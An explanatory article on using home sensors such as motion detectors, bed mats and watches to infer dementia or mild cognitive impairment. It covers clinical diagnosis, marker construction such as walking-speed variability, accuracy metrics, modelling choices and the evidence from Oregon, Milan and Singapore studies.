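# Inferring Dementia from Passive Behaviour Monitoring in the Home: Reliability and Clinical Validation

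## What does it mean to infer dementia from behaviour at home?

Passive monitoring collects data from everyday life without asking the person to do a test or task. Researchers have monitored older people at home with motion detectors, door contacts, bed sensors and smartwatches, and have searched the data for signs of dementia, or of the milder decline that sometimes comes before it. These devices record movement, sleep and the use of household objects. They do not measure memory or reasoning, so a clinician or a computer model has to infer any decline in these abilities from the data.

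### One home in Milan

The EU-funded SERENADE project puts sensors in the homes of people in Milan who live alone and have mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a measurable decline in thinking that still leaves them able to manage daily life largely unaided. Civitarese, Fiori and colleagues (2025) describe the sensors in *The SERENADE project*. Magnetic contacts register when someone opens the front door, the fridge, a food cupboard or the medicine cupboard. Infrared and radar detectors register when someone is in a room. A temperature sensor near the stove picks up cooking, a humidity sensor in the bathroom picks up showers, and metered plugs show when the television or microwave is on. A mat under the mattress tracks sleep and heart rate, a watch counts steps, and a Bluetooth toothbrush records when it is used. A small computer in the home stores the readings and sends them every night to a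 hospital server, under a code instead of a name. The team left out cameras and microphones because it expected residents to find them too intrusive.

Software condenses a day's time-stamped events in such a home into a few quantities. *X-BCD* (Civitarese and Bettini, 2026), which describes a program for the same project, gives a sample summary of one person's usual weekday night. The person was in bed from 11.03 pm to 7.48 am, slept about eight hours, woke three times, was awake for roughly 45 minutes and got out of bed once. The program compares periods of at least three months, and a language model then describes the differences for a clinician. In a sample on physical activity, a weekday routine that had covered about 69% of days had disappeared, and Sunday steps had dropped from about 6,700 to 4,100. According to the write-up, the changes "might reflect a simplification or fragmentation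 of the daily activity structure". Civitarese and Bettini instruct the model to use cautious language and do not intend its suggestions as a diagnosis.

The case of one participant, whom the researchers call Alice, shows how much interpretation it takes to infer dementia from sensor data. The temperature near her stove peaked less often at lunchtime, and the front-door sensor and lack of movement indoors showed that she was going out more often at that hour. Her bed mat recorded less deep sleep and more REM sleep, which the project's clinicians thought might indicate that the disease was progressing. Treating the stove data as a sign of cognitive decline requires assuming that a temperature peak means a hot meal, that fewer peaks mean a lasting change of habit, and that trouble with planning or memory caused the change. Cooking tests can check the first assumption. It is much harder to establish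 a medical cause, since a person may simply have found company for lunch. Clinicians had also diagnosed Alice's MCI before anyone installed a sensor, so the equipment was tracking a condition they already knew about.

### Dementia, mild cognitive impairment and late diagnosis

Dementia is a decline in thinking or memory severe enough to interfere with independent daily life. Several diseases can cause it. The most common is Alzheimer's disease, which accounts for an estimated 60–80% of cases (Yamasaki and Kumagai, 2021, *Nonwearable Sensor-Based In-Home Assessment of Subtle Daily Behavioral Changes*). *Alzheimer’s disease*, a review for clinicians, lists the criteria for dementia from the US National Institute on Aging and the Alzheimer's Association. The symptoms must interfere with work or social life and be a decline from the person's earlier state. They must not be due to another mental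 disorder or to delirium, which is sudden confusion often caused by illness or medication. They must also affect at least two of five areas: learning and recalling information, reasoning and judgment, visual and spatial ability, language, and personality or behaviour.

People with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) do not meet the threshold for dementia because their daily life remains largely intact. Civitarese and Bettini report that MCI affects 12–18% of people aged 60 or older. Some of these people progress to dementia, some stay stable and some return to normal. When the cause is a neurodegenerative disease, one that progressively damages nerve cells, about a third may develop dementia within five years.

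Daily function marks the border between MCI and dementia, which gives home monitoring a stronger claim to relevance than most indirect measures. Clinicians divide daily function into basic activities, such as washing, dressing and eating, and instrumental activities, such as cooking, shopping and managing money or medication, which demand more planning. Seelye, Leese and colleagues (2020) point out in *Feasibility of In-Home Sensor Monitoring to Detect Mild Cognitive Impairment* that difficulties with instrumental activities appear earlier in the disease. But people with MCI, like people ageing normally, still cook, go out and take their tablets, so a sensor system has to tell the two groups apart by small changes in pace, regularity or timing.

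Researchers turned to such small changes partly because dementia is diagnosed late. Kusoro, Roche and colleagues (2025), in *Time to Diagnosis in Dementia*, pooled ten studies and found an average of 3.5 years between the first symptoms and diagnosis, and 4.1 years for people whose dementia began young. These figures are approximate because the date of the first symptoms came from carers, patients or medical records, and they cover only people who were eventually diagnosed. In high-income countries, 35–50% of people with dementia have no diagnosis. To get one, the person or their family must notice a problem, connect it with dementia and decide to see a doctor, but many mistake the early signs for normal ageing.

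The usual argument for detecting dementia earlier is that people can still state their wishes for care and put their finances in order (Matias, Prociów and colleagues, 2026, *Passive digital health technologies for Alzheimer’s disease screening and diagnosis*). But earlier detection is not necessarily better. Kusoro and colleagues report a growing preference for a "timely" diagnosis, which comes when the person and the family are ready for it, and they note that quantitative evidence of direct benefit remains limited.

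Clinic visits are also poorly suited to measuring slow change, because people tend to report how the last few days went and get better at memory tests by repeating them. Thomas, Beattie and colleagues (2020) argue for home sensors in *An Ecologically Valid, Longitudinal, and Unbiased Assessment of Treatment Efficacy* because a slope estimated from hundreds of daily measurements is much more certain than one estimated from a handful of yearly test scores. This advantage applies to whatever the sensors measure, so it does not show that they are measuring cognition.

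### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

In most western countries, a general practitioner who suspects dementia refers the patient to a memory clinic. The assessment begins with a history. *The role of general practitioners in dementia diagnosis* compares 15 national and regional guidelines, all of which recommend speaking to an informant, usually a relative, as well as to the patient. The doctor asks about memory, everyday tasks and relationships. The doctor also asks about hearing, eyesight and mood, because deafness or depression can look like cognitive decline.

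Cognitive testing follows. A general practitioner may use a brief test such as the Mini-Mental State Examination, a set of questions and tasks scored out of 30. A full neuropsychological assessment takes much longer. Seelye and colleagues gave military veterans in Minnesota one that covered attention, working memory, longer-term memory, language, visual construction and executive function, which is the ability to plan, switch between tasks and hold back a habitual response. Participants retold a story after hearing it, named pictures, and copied a complex figure and later drew it from memory.

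The clinician then has to establish how the person manages at home, usually by questionnaire. Yamasaki and Kumagai describe the weaknesses of the available methods. Patients who answer for themselves may lack insight into their difficulties, and an informant's anxiety or exhaustion can colour the answers. Having a trained rater watch the patient carry out simulated tasks is more objective, but it costs more, takes place in an artificial setting and covers only a few activities.

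*Physician Practice Patterns Associated with Diagnostic Evaluation of Patients* reports that a dementia diagnosis often depends on excluding other explanations for the symptoms. In the Oregon study by Thomas and colleagues, the work-up included a blood count, a chemistry panel, tests of thyroid function and vitamin B12, and a brain scan by magnetic resonance imaging or computed tomography, which can reveal strokes, tumours or a build-up of fluid.

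By this stage the clinician may be confident that the patient has dementia but not know which disease is causing it. If the clinician strongly suspects Alzheimer's disease, the Belgian expert statement *Biomarker‐Based Diagnosis and Care Pathways for Alzheimer's Disease* recommends proceeding step by step to blood markers, spinal fluid analysis or an amyloid PET scan, which shows deposits of the protein amyloid in the brain. If suspicion is low, it recommends looking for other diagnoses.

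Clinicians can err at any of these steps. Even so, researchers usually use the diagnosis from a full clinical assessment as the reference standard against which they score a monitoring system.

### What home sensors capture of that assessment

Home sensors mainly inform the part of the assessment that covers daily function, where they can improve on a questionnaire. Thomas and colleagues compare the two approaches. A clinician times one walk with a stopwatch, whereas four infrared detectors in a line on the ceiling time many walks a day, and software takes the weekly median. Patients estimate how faithfully they take their medication on a scale from 0 to 100%, whereas an electronic pillbox logs each time a lid opens, although this does not show whether anyone swallowed the tablet.

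The equipment consists of ambient and wearable sensors. Ambient sensors are fixed in the home and include infrared motion detectors, door contacts, bed mats, temperature sensors and metered plugs. Some newer devices send out weak radio signals and analyse the reflections from a person's body. Rama, Zuberi and colleagues (2025) report in *Clinical Outcomes of Passive Sensors in Remote Monitoring* that software can estimate walking speed, sleep and breathing from these reflections. They also describe bed sensors with a film sensitive enough to detect the pressure of a heartbeat. Wearable sensors, mostly wristwatches, stay with one person indoors and outdoors.

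*Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (Kadem, Masri and colleagues, 2025) compares wearable and ambient sensors. A wearable gives more precise measurements, but somebody has to remember to put it on and charge it, which is hard for a person with failing memory. An ambient sensor needs no action from the resident, but it cannot easily tell one occupant from another. For example, the British data in *TIHM* (Palermo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) come from the homes of 56 people, most of whom lived with a partner, and mix the patients' movements with those of carers and visitors.

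Gaps in the data are common with both. Mathews, Mulavelil and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility and acceptability of an in-home digital device health and activity assessment*, followed seven people in five Texas homes for a year and obtained watch data on 49% to 98% of days, depending on the person and the period. In Milan, one patient found the mat under the mattress, could not remember what it was, and unplugged it.

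Other parts of the clinical assessment are missing from the data. Motion detectors do not test recall, for example. The tablet in the Milan homes asks spoken questions once a week to test it, but that is active testing rather than passive monitoring. Thyroid disease, a small stroke and Alzheimer's disease might all slow a person's walk, so a slower walk does not identify the cause. A daughter can also tell the doctor that her mother used to do the whole family's accounts, whereas a monitoring system can compare the mother only with her own behaviour since installation, and by then her decline may be years old.

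### Four uses for the same sensors

Researchers and regulators call the stated purpose of a system its intended use. The same sensors can serve at least four intended uses, and each needs its own evidence.

Population screening looks for the condition among people who have not complained of anything. Most of them are well, so even a low rate of false alarms causes many people needless worry, and the organisers have to show that taking part benefits people. Triage is the narrower task of deciding who should go on to fuller assessment, for instance when a memory clinic has more referrals than appointments. The evidence for it has to come from the people who would be triaged, many of whom have depression, poor sleep or arthritis. Matias and colleagues count triage as part of screening, but the distinction is worth keeping because a system that sorts worried patients usefully may do badly among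 the general public.

Diagnosis requires far more. It is a conclusion about one person that holds up against full clinical assessment and, if the claim is about Alzheimer's disease, identifies the cause. The word needs care in this literature because some researchers use it differently. Matias and colleagues use it for research in which a model sorts participants into groups that clinicians have already defined, and they state that they do not mean an independent clinical decision.

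The monitoring in the Milan and British homes follows people after diagnosis. The system compares each person with their own earlier record, so researchers don't need a healthy comparison group, but they do need to show that changes in the record go with changes in the person's condition. Success at this does not show that a system can detect dementia. A bed mat might track worsening sleep very well in a man with Alzheimer's disease but be useless for distinguishing him from other people who sleep poorly.

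### How researchers count right and wrong answers

Suppose that 100 people live with home sensors for a year and that clinicians then assess all of them. The numbers here are invented.

| | Clinicians find the condition | Clinicians do not find it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the person | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| System does not flag the person | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Both take the clinicians' findings as given, but someone who has just been flagged needs to know how likely they are to have the condition. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition, is 16 of 24, or 67%, so one flag in three is a false alarm. The negative predictive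 value, the share of unflagged people who do not have the condition, is 72 of 76, or 95%.

Some studies also report accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. Accuracy here is 88%, but a system that never flagged anybody would score 80%.

Most models produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system flags a person. A lower threshold catches more of the 20 affected people but raises more false alarms among the other 80. Researchers often avoid this choice by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. They then report the area under this receiver operating characteristic curve, the AUC. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen affected person scores higher than a randomly chosen unaffected one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 20 affected and 80 unaffected people there are 1,600 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.90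 means the affected person has the higher score in 1,440 of them.

An AUC is useful for comparing models, but a doctor cannot use it alone to work out how many flags will be false. That number depends on the threshold and on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people the system monitors. If only 5 of the 100 people had the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value much lower than 67%.

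## How does a system turn sensor signals into a prediction?

Sensors in the home log events. Software discards the faulty records and condenses the rest into digital markers, which are quantities, such as weekly walking speed, used as signs of health. A model turns these markers into a score, and the system raises an alert when the score crosses a threshold. Each step depends on an assumption about what the readings mean, and a mistake in an early step carries through to the alert.

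### From raw events to daily markers

*DomusFM* (Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues, 2026) represents everything that happens in a home as a stream of events, each with a time, a sensor and an on or off state. It converts continuous readings into the same form, so a sustained rise in bathroom humidity becomes a "hot water running" event that ends when the humidity falls. This assumes that nothing else makes the bathroom humid, but a rack of wet laundry could be mistaken for a shower.

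If a motion detector reports nothing all afternoon, the resident may be out, asleep or sitting still, or the battery may have died. The Oregon Center for Aging and Technology (ORCATECH), which had equipped more than 480 homes by 2015, uses door sensors that send an hourly "heartbeat" signal to show that they still work (Lyons, Austin and colleagues, 2015, *Pervasive Computing Technologies to Continuously Assess Alzheimer’s Disease Progression and Intervention Efficacy*).

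Researchers clean sensor data by removing what they do not trust. Rana, Austin and colleagues (2014), in *Continuous Gait Velocity Estimation using Houseohld Motion Detectors*, analysed data from 74 Oregon residents without dementia, with an average of 630 days each. They dropped any day with an overnight guest, a technician's visit or a sensor failure. But they relied on the residents to report these days in an online survey, and a person with failing memory may forget to mention a guest.

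Some markers are simple counts, while others have to be inferred. Motion detectors and bed mats cannot observe sleep directly, so software infers it from stillness and may count someone lying awake as asleep. To estimate time spent out of the home, the Oregon researchers trained a small model on data from the exit-door sensor and the detectors in particular rooms. It recognised 94% of the periods when the resident was out and 97.5% of those when they were in, but the data came from only four people. Motion detectors are a poor gauge of physical activity until researchers calibrate them against a wearable device, according to *Wearable Based Calibration of Contactless In-home Motion Sensors for Physical Activity Monitoring* (Schütz, Saner and colleagues, 2021).

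If a system stores bedtimes of 11 pm and 1 am as 23 and 1, it will treat them as 22 hours apart. Civitarese and Bettini avoid this in X-BCD, their program for the Milan homes, by representing each time as a point on a circle, which keeps times on either side of midnight close together.

### Walking speed from four ceiling sensors

In the ORCATECH homes, four ceiling sensors time residents' walks. They sit in a line, 2 feet (61 cm) apart, and their view is so narrow that each fires only when someone passes directly underneath. Suppose a resident triggers the last sensor 3.05 seconds after the first (an invented figure). She has covered three gaps of 61 cm, or 183 cm, so her speed is 183 ÷ 3.05 = 60 cm per second.

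This calculation assumes that she walked straight through at a steady pace. If she stopped halfway, the pause counts as walking time and the calculated speed is too low. Faulty firings can also produce implausibly high speeds. Rana and colleagues found values such as 450 cm per second, a running speed, and kept only speeds within two standard deviations of the mean. The slowest remaining speed was 2.44 cm per second. At that pace the line takes 75 seconds to cross, so the filtered data almost certainly still include pauses.

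*Unobtrusive and ubiquitous in-home monitoring* (Hagler, Austin and colleagues, 2010) checked the method against a commercial gait mat, a walkway that measures footfalls. Over 882 walks by 27 people, the average error in walking speed was 7.1 cm per second, and a simple calibration cut it to 1.1 cm per second. The errors on individual walks still had a standard deviation of 9.1 cm per second. Averaging over a week removes much of this scatter. One participant in the study by Rana and colleagues crossed the line about six times a day, or 42 times a week. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the weekly average is 9.1 ÷ √42, or about 1.4 cm per second.

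Researchers also calculate how much the speed varies within the week, using the coefficient of variation (COV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, times 100. The two weeks below are invented and have only seven walks each.

| | Speeds of seven walks (cm per second) | Mean | Standard deviation | COV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 50, 70, 60, 65, 55, 68, 52 | 60 | 7.9 | 13% |
| Week 30 | 40, 80, 60, 75, 45, 72, 48 | 60 | 16.0 | 27% |

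For week 1, the squared differences between each speed and the mean add up to 378. Dividing by six, one less than the number of walks, gives 63, and the square root of that, 7.9, is the standard deviation. A system that tracked only average speed would find no difference between the two weeks, even though the COV has doubled.

Measurement error largely averages out of the mean walking speed, but it adds to the COV however many walks the week contains. People in the test by Hagler and colleagues walked at 102 cm per second on average. At that speed, a measurement scatter of 9.1 cm per second could by itself produce a COV of about 9% in someone whose pace never changed. If the scatter stays constant, it does little harm to a system that looks only for change. But if a sensor works loose, the COV can rise even though the resident walks as before.

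People also walk differently at home than under observation. Hayes, Hagler and colleagues (2009) found in *Unobtrusive assessment of walking speed in the home using inexpensive PIR sensors* that a timed walk in the clinic overestimated the typical walking speed of 18 people. Clinic norms are therefore poor thresholds for walking speeds measured at home.

Rana and colleagues tried to get more measurements of walking speed by timing how long residents took to move between rooms, using the ordinary motion detector in each room. For one resident this gave about 121 timings a day. But these detectors cannot fire again for six seconds, so if someone triggers the kitchen sensor and lingers for five seconds before leaving, the wait is counted as walking time. Quick transitions are less likely to include a wait, so Rana and colleagues tested the faster timings as well as the average. On average, their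 model's estimate of daily mean speed was within 2.5 cm per second of the speed measured by the ceiling line. They had to fit the model separately for each pair of sensors, because the distance between sensors varies from home to home.

### Why variability might change before speed

The physiological argument is that healthy people time their strides automatically. *Gait variability* reviews experiments in which healthy volunteers walked while repeatedly subtracting seven from a number. They slowed down, but their stride timing stayed just as regular. In people with Parkinson's disease, whose automatic control of walking is impaired, a second task also made the timing less regular. If cognitive disease damages this control, a person has to pay attention to walking, and lapses of attention would make the walk uneven even if the average speed did not fall. One study in the review contradicts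 the claim that the control is automatic and links stride timing to executive function, which would also connect uneven walking with cognition.

In *Increased Temporal Gait Variability over Time Is Related to Future Dementia* (2023), Tian, Resnick and colleagues followed older people in Baltimore. Stride timing grew irregular more quickly in the 24 people who later developed dementia than in the 387 who stayed cognitively normal, and this began before symptoms appeared. Average gait measures did not show this difference. Irregularity did not rise faster in the 41 people who developed mild cognitive impairment (MCI), which weakens the case for using it to detect MCI.

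The home marker also measures a different kind of variability. Tian and colleagues used motion analysis to compare one stride with the next, whereas the ceiling line yields a single speed for each walk, so its COV describes how much speed varies between walks over a week. A man who walks slowly to bed and hurries to the telephone will have a high COV even if his strides are regular within each walk. The laboratory findings therefore support the home marker only indirectly.

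There is less direct evidence from homes. In an early ORCATECH study of 14 people, the COV of walking speed was twice as high in the group with MCI as in the healthy group. *Use of High-Frequency In-Home Monitoring Data May Reduce Sample Sizes Needed* (Dodge, Zhu and colleagues, 2015) tracked 119 people living alone, 17 of whom developed MCI. Before diagnosis, these 17 were more likely than the others to have weeks of unusually variable walking, but not significantly more likely to have weeks of unusually slow walking. After a year, the odds of an unusually variable week were about 28% lower in people who stayed well. This probably overstates the difference, because Dodge and colleagues tried three cut-offs for "unusually variable" and reported the ones with the strongest results.

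The COV also does not always rise with impairment. An earlier analysis of 93 residents, *In-home walking speeds and variability trajectories associated with mild cognitive impairment* (2012), found that people with the form of MCI that mainly spares memory tended to fall into either the most variable or the least variable group. The researchers suggested that variability might be high early in MCI and low later on. If so, a system that flagged only high variability would miss people at the later stage. A Canadian expert statement, *Consensus on Shared Measures of Mobility and Cognition*, adds that stride variability can increase just because someone walks slower than 40 cm per second. Many walks at home are that slow; in the data that Rana and colleagues cleaned, the mean speed was 55 cm per second with a standard deviation of 34.

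### Comparing a person with other people

A system needs something to compare its markers with. In a between-person design, researchers collect markers from people whom clinicians have already assessed, then train a model to find combinations that separate those with MCI from those without. The model then classifies each new person. For example, *Deep learning for early detection of mild cognitive impairment* (2025) used 34 markers of sleep, activity, regularity and time out of the home, computed over 30 days for 137 people, 61 of whom had MCI.

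This design can give an answer after a month, but it needs many diagnosed people, and the model is trained as if their diagnoses were correct. People are also diagnosed much less often than sensors record data. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Home Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection*, Subagdja, Shanthoshigaa and colleagues monitored older people in Singapore and labelled each day's data with the result of the closest annual assessment, generally one within six months. A day in March could therefore be labelled "MCI" because of an assessment in August, although the person may still have been well in March.

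The typical error is to mistake a lasting trait for a decline. Someone who has always walked slowly, slept badly and stayed at home may resemble the MCI group without having declined. A fast walker can also slow down a lot and still look healthy compared with other people.

### Comparing a person with their own past

A within-person design avoids this error by comparing each resident with their own record. Dodge and colleagues used the first 90 days as a baseline and calculated the speed below which the slowest 10% of each participant's baseline walking fell. Subject A started out much slower than subject B. In later weeks, A fell below the personal threshold 11% of the time, about as often as expected by chance, whereas B did so 79% of the time. B had clearly slowed down but never dropped below 39.3 cm per second, the equivalent threshold for the whole group, so a comparison with other people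 would have missed the change.

This approach can detect a change without diagnoses, but it needs months or years of data on each person. Its output is also weaker, because it shows that behaviour has changed but not why. *Current State of Non-wearable Sensor Technologies for Monitoring Activity Patterns* (Narasimhan, Muthukumaran and McGlade, 2021) reviewed 12 studies, and only half of them modelled change over time.

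X-BCD takes the within-person approach. For each area of life, such as sleep schedule or cooking, it scales the daily markers so that none dominates because of its units. It then searches for the dates that best divide the record into periods of consistent behaviour. The best dates give the smallest total when the program adds up the squared distances between each day and its period's average, plus a fixed penalty for each extra division. The researchers set this penalty at 60. Without it, the program would divide the record into as many periods as it could.

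Suppose a single marker averages 0.5 standard deviations above its overall mean for 100 days and 0.5 below it for the next 100. Dividing the record between the two periods lowers the total by 200 × 0.5², or 50, which is less than the penalty, so the program reports no change. If each period lasted 150 days, the reduction would be 75, which is more than the penalty, and the program would report a change.

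It then looks for routines within each period by grouping similar days, leaving out days that resemble no others. It can tell whether a routine has stayed stable, drifted, disappeared, split or merged with another by matching the groups before and after a change. If someone who used to sleep late at weekends now keeps weekday hours all week, two sleep routines have merged. A single score for the size of the change would leave out this detail, which a clinician would want to ask about.

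Nobody had recorded when the 17 participants' behaviour changed, so Civitarese and Bettini could not measure how often X-BCD was right. They compared eight patients whose MCI clinicians attributed to a neurodegenerative disease with nine whose MCI had other causes. Sleep changed more often in the second group, which the researchers read as a sign of preserved flexibility, while steps and stair-climbing changed more often in the first, which they read as a sign of disruption. Both readings are plausible, but the researchers made them after seeing the results, and together they allow frequent change to indicate either better or worse health. The researchers present such findings as hypotheses.

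In this design, any lasting change unrelated to cognition can cause a false alarm. Civitarese and Bettini list travel, the seasons, sensor faults and changes in how consistently people wear the watch as examples. Lyons and colleagues warn that a person with dementia may also keep to a very rigid routine to hide or compensate for the decline, so the system could miss it.

### The models and what pretraining adds

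Logistic regression is the simplest model in common use. It multiplies each marker by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A clinician can see from the weights which markers drive the score. In its basic form, however, the score can only rise or only fall as a marker increases, so the model cannot treat both very high and very low walking variability as suspicious.

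A decision tree can do this because it applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the COV is above 25% and, if not, whether it is below 8%. A single tree tends to fit the quirks of its training data. A random forest trains many trees, each on a random part of the data, and combines their predictions by vote.

Deep networks pass the data through many layers of adjustable weights and can use the order of events instead of relying on averages. Order matters because, as Fiori and colleagues point out, movement in the hallway means something different after movement in the bedroom than after the front door has opened. But a network has so many weights that, with only 61 people with MCI to learn from, it may memorise those individuals instead of learning what they have in common.

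Pretraining reduces this problem by letting the network learn first from data without diagnoses, which are far easier to collect. One method is to hide part of a record and have the network reconstruct it. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) describes a model trained this way, whose developers hid scattered 20-minute stretches, whole blocks of time (as if the wearer had taken the device off) and entire sensors (as if they had failed). To fill these gaps well, a network has to learn regularities such as the link between steps and heart rate. Another method, contrastive learning, trains the network to give related stretches of data similar internal descriptions and unrelated stretches different ones.

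Researchers can then freeze most of the network and use data from the few diagnosed people only to train a small final layer. Fiori and colleagues tested whether pretraining carries over to new homes by pretraining a model on several public smart-home datasets and testing it on one they had left out, repeating this for seven datasets. Their model outperformed the alternatives at recognising activities, predicting the next events and grouping similar behaviour, but these tasks did not include diagnosis.

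*Deep learning for early detection of mild cognitive impairment* applied contrastive pretraining to diagnosis, and its network clearly beat logistic regression and a decision tree. That comparison alone doesn't show whether the improvement came from the pretraining or from the network's ability to process sequences. Pretraining also doesn't increase the small number of diagnosed people available for testing. Civitarese and Bettini avoided learned descriptions in X-BCD, partly because clinicians would struggle to interpret them.

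### Filling in or encoding the gaps

Most models need a value for every marker, but home data often have gaps. Researchers can discard incomplete weeks, though this may leave little data. Another common method is to fill each gap from similar records. If a week has no sleep data, for example, the software finds weeks with similar outings and movement and uses their average sleep. This assumes that people with similar activity also have similar sleep.

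A model can also be designed to ignore missing values. Subagdja and colleagues scale every marker to between 0 and 1 and enter it with its difference from 1, so that 0.7 becomes (0.7, 0.3). They enter a missing value as (1, 1). Their network learns by keeping the smaller of each stored number and the new one, and no stored number exceeds 1, so a missing marker does not change what the network has learned. *LSM-2* (2025) describes a network for wearable data that also ignores missing stretches. During pretraining, its developers hide some of the recorded readings as well and score the network only on those, because they can check the true values. The 2026 wearable model uses the same method.

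All these methods lose information if the gap itself is a symptom. For example, if a woman stops charging her watch because she forgets, filling the gap with typical values hides a possible sign of dementia. But a model that treats gaps as a sign of dementia may also flag people who have a poor internet connection.

### From score to alert

Choosing the alert threshold requires knowing how likely MCI is at a given score. A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance of MCI only if researchers have checked this in people like those being monitored. In the 137-person study, 45% of participants had MCI. The share among older people in general is far lower, so a model trained on such a group can overstate their chance of having it.

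The system also needs a rule for how long a change must last before it counts. If the threshold is set at the slowest 10% of a person's baseline weeks, someone whose walking never changes will still cross it in about five weeks a year. Requiring four slow weeks in a row would make false alarms very rare if weeks were independent, but a bad cold or a sore hip can last a month. X-BCD sets a minimum period of three months, so it cannot detect a change until three months after it begins. The current version also scales each marker using the complete record, including the days after the change, so it can only detect changes retrospectively. Civitarese and Bettini leave a live version to future work, along with the question of how much evidence it should gather before alerting anyone.

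## How accurate have these systems been in studies?

In the earliest studies of home sensors, researchers only compared the average behaviour of people with MCI with that of people without it. Later teams trained models to sort individuals into the two groups and reported how often the models were right. Only a handful of studies have followed people over time to learn whether sensor data can predict who will decline, which is what a family hoping for early warning would want to know.

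### Differences between groups

Much of the early evidence comes from the Oregon homes. Yamasaki and Kumagai summarise four comparisons.

| Behaviour and year | People without MCI | People with MCI | Monitoring | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed, 2008 | 7 | 7 | At least 6 months | Speed about twice as variable with MCI |
| Walking speed, 2012 | 54 | 39 | About 3 years | Slower walking in the 31 people whose MCI mainly spared memory |
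| Sleep, 2014 | 29 | 16 | 6 months | Less disturbed sleep in the 6 people whose MCI mainly affected memory |
| Time at home, 2015 | 75 | 10 | Up to 1 year | 1.67 hours more at home with MCI |

The groups are small, and with seven people on each side, one or two erratic walkers can account for much of a twofold difference. Participants in the 2008 study were also about 89 years old on average, older than most people doctors would want to screen. In the 2014 study, the six people with memory problems slept better than the healthy group, so a system that treated poor sleep as a sign of MCI would have misclassified them.

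In *In-Home Mobility Frequency and Stability in Older Adults Living Alone*, Wu, Dodge and colleagues (2021) used a larger sample and measured how reliable their markers were. They analysed an average of 206 days of data from each of 139 people, 19 of whom had MCI. Some participants came from Oregon and others from a Chicago study of older African Americans. In Oregon, MCI meant a score of 0.5 on the Clinical Dementia Rating, a clinician's rating of memory and daily function on which 0 means no impairment. In Chicago, a neuropsychologist decided who had MCI after reviewing test results, education and any movement or sensory problems.

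Wu and colleagues counted trips between rooms, leaving out any room that the resident passed through within 20 seconds. In the first week, people with MCI made 119 trips a day and the others made 111, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also calculated a stability score, which measures how closely the hourly pattern of trips repeated from day to day. The score is the variance of the average 24-hour profile divided by the variance of all the hourly counts in the week. It equals 1 if every day has the same hourly counts, and it falls as the days become less alike.

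Stability did differ, averaging about 0.3 in people with MCI and 0.4 in the others, a gap of roughly one standard deviation. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this gap corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76. After Wu and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, time out of the home and other factors, the gap shrank to 0.04. The typical measurement error in one person's weekly score was 0.09. One week's score is therefore of very little use for assessing an individual, although averaging many weeks would reduce the error.

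More monitoring has not always produced clearer differences between homes with and without a resident who has MCI. In *Differences in Life Space Activity Patterns Between Older Adults* (2023), Muurling and colleagues analysed data from 129 homes with one resident and 52 with a couple, monitored for an average of 719 days. At least one resident had MCI in 51 of these homes. The data came from the Collaborative Aging Research Using Technology (CART) initiative, a US programme that installs the same sensor system in homes at several sites. The researchers examined time out of the home, the use of four rooms, and a composite called independent life space activity. Only the composite varied with MCI, as Rama and colleagues note in their review.

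### The Singapore feasibility study

Rawtaer, Mahendran and colleagues (2020), in *Early Detection of Mild Cognitive Impairment With In-Home Sensors*, tried to record forgetfulness directly. They screened 59 older people living alone in Singapore, of whom 49 completed two months of monitoring, 28 with MCI and 21 without. A consensus panel had assigned people to these groups using cognitive tests and the Clinical Dementia Rating. The researchers who processed the sensor data did not know which group each person was in. Besides motion sensors, a bed sensor and a wristband, the team used a sensor on the medicine box, and tags on keys and wallets to detect when someone went out without them.

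People with MCI took an average of 3,407 steps a day, compared with 4,033 for the others. They woke about twice a night instead of once and spent 33 minutes less away from home each day. None of the ten differences the researchers tested was statistically significant. Step counts varied widely within each group, so the 626-step gap was only a quarter of a standard deviation. A study would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

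The measures of forgetfulness were more disappointing. The system recorded healthy participants as forgetting their keys 21 times a month and their wallets 24 times, although they went out only about once a day. It recorded people with MCI as forgetting their keys less often, 17 times a month. Figures this high suggest that the tags were mostly registering something other than forgetting. Rawtaer and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the medicine box, because a person may skip a dose on purpose.

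The study was meant to test whether such a system was practical, and it found that it was. Of the 49 participants, 41 gave positive feedback. Many said they felt safer, partly because the system sent an alert if it detected no movement for eight hours, which is unrelated to cognition. Secondary accounts can make the findings sound stronger than they were. Yamasaki and Kumagai list lower activity and broken sleep among the main findings without mentioning that neither was significant. Subagdja and colleagues have since reported that a network combining many markers reliably predicted MCI in Singapore.

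### An AUC of 0.97 and an AUC of 0.72

A difference between averages does not show how often a system would be right about a patient. In 2015 Akl and colleagues trained models to detect MCI using data from 97 older people, 18 of whom had MCI, collected over an average of about 172 weeks. Ceiling sensors measured walking speed, and other sensors registered movement in each room and the opening of doors. The researchers trained a random forest and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups. With 24 weeks of data at a time, they reached an AUC of 0.97.

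Wu and colleagues cite other work that estimated how likely a person was to be in each room of the home. Over 12 weeks, models of this kind reached an average AUC of only 0.72.

Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. The 2015 models had data on walking, and their most useful inputs included variability in weekly walking speed and walking speed in the mornings and evenings. They also used behaviour data from a period twice as long. Half a year gives a steadier estimate of how much someone's pace varies and includes more of the seasonal change that might otherwise look like decline.

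The 2015 models also used age and gender, which were among the strongest predictors. MCI becomes more common with age, so a model can partly separate the groups without any sensors. An AUC of 0.97 for sensors, age and gender combined therefore does not show how much the sensors contributed. *Evaluating changes in gait and activity associated with cognitive impairment* describes a CART study designed to avoid this problem by matching 16 people who scored 0.5 on the Clinical Dementia Rating with 16 others of similar age, sex and education.

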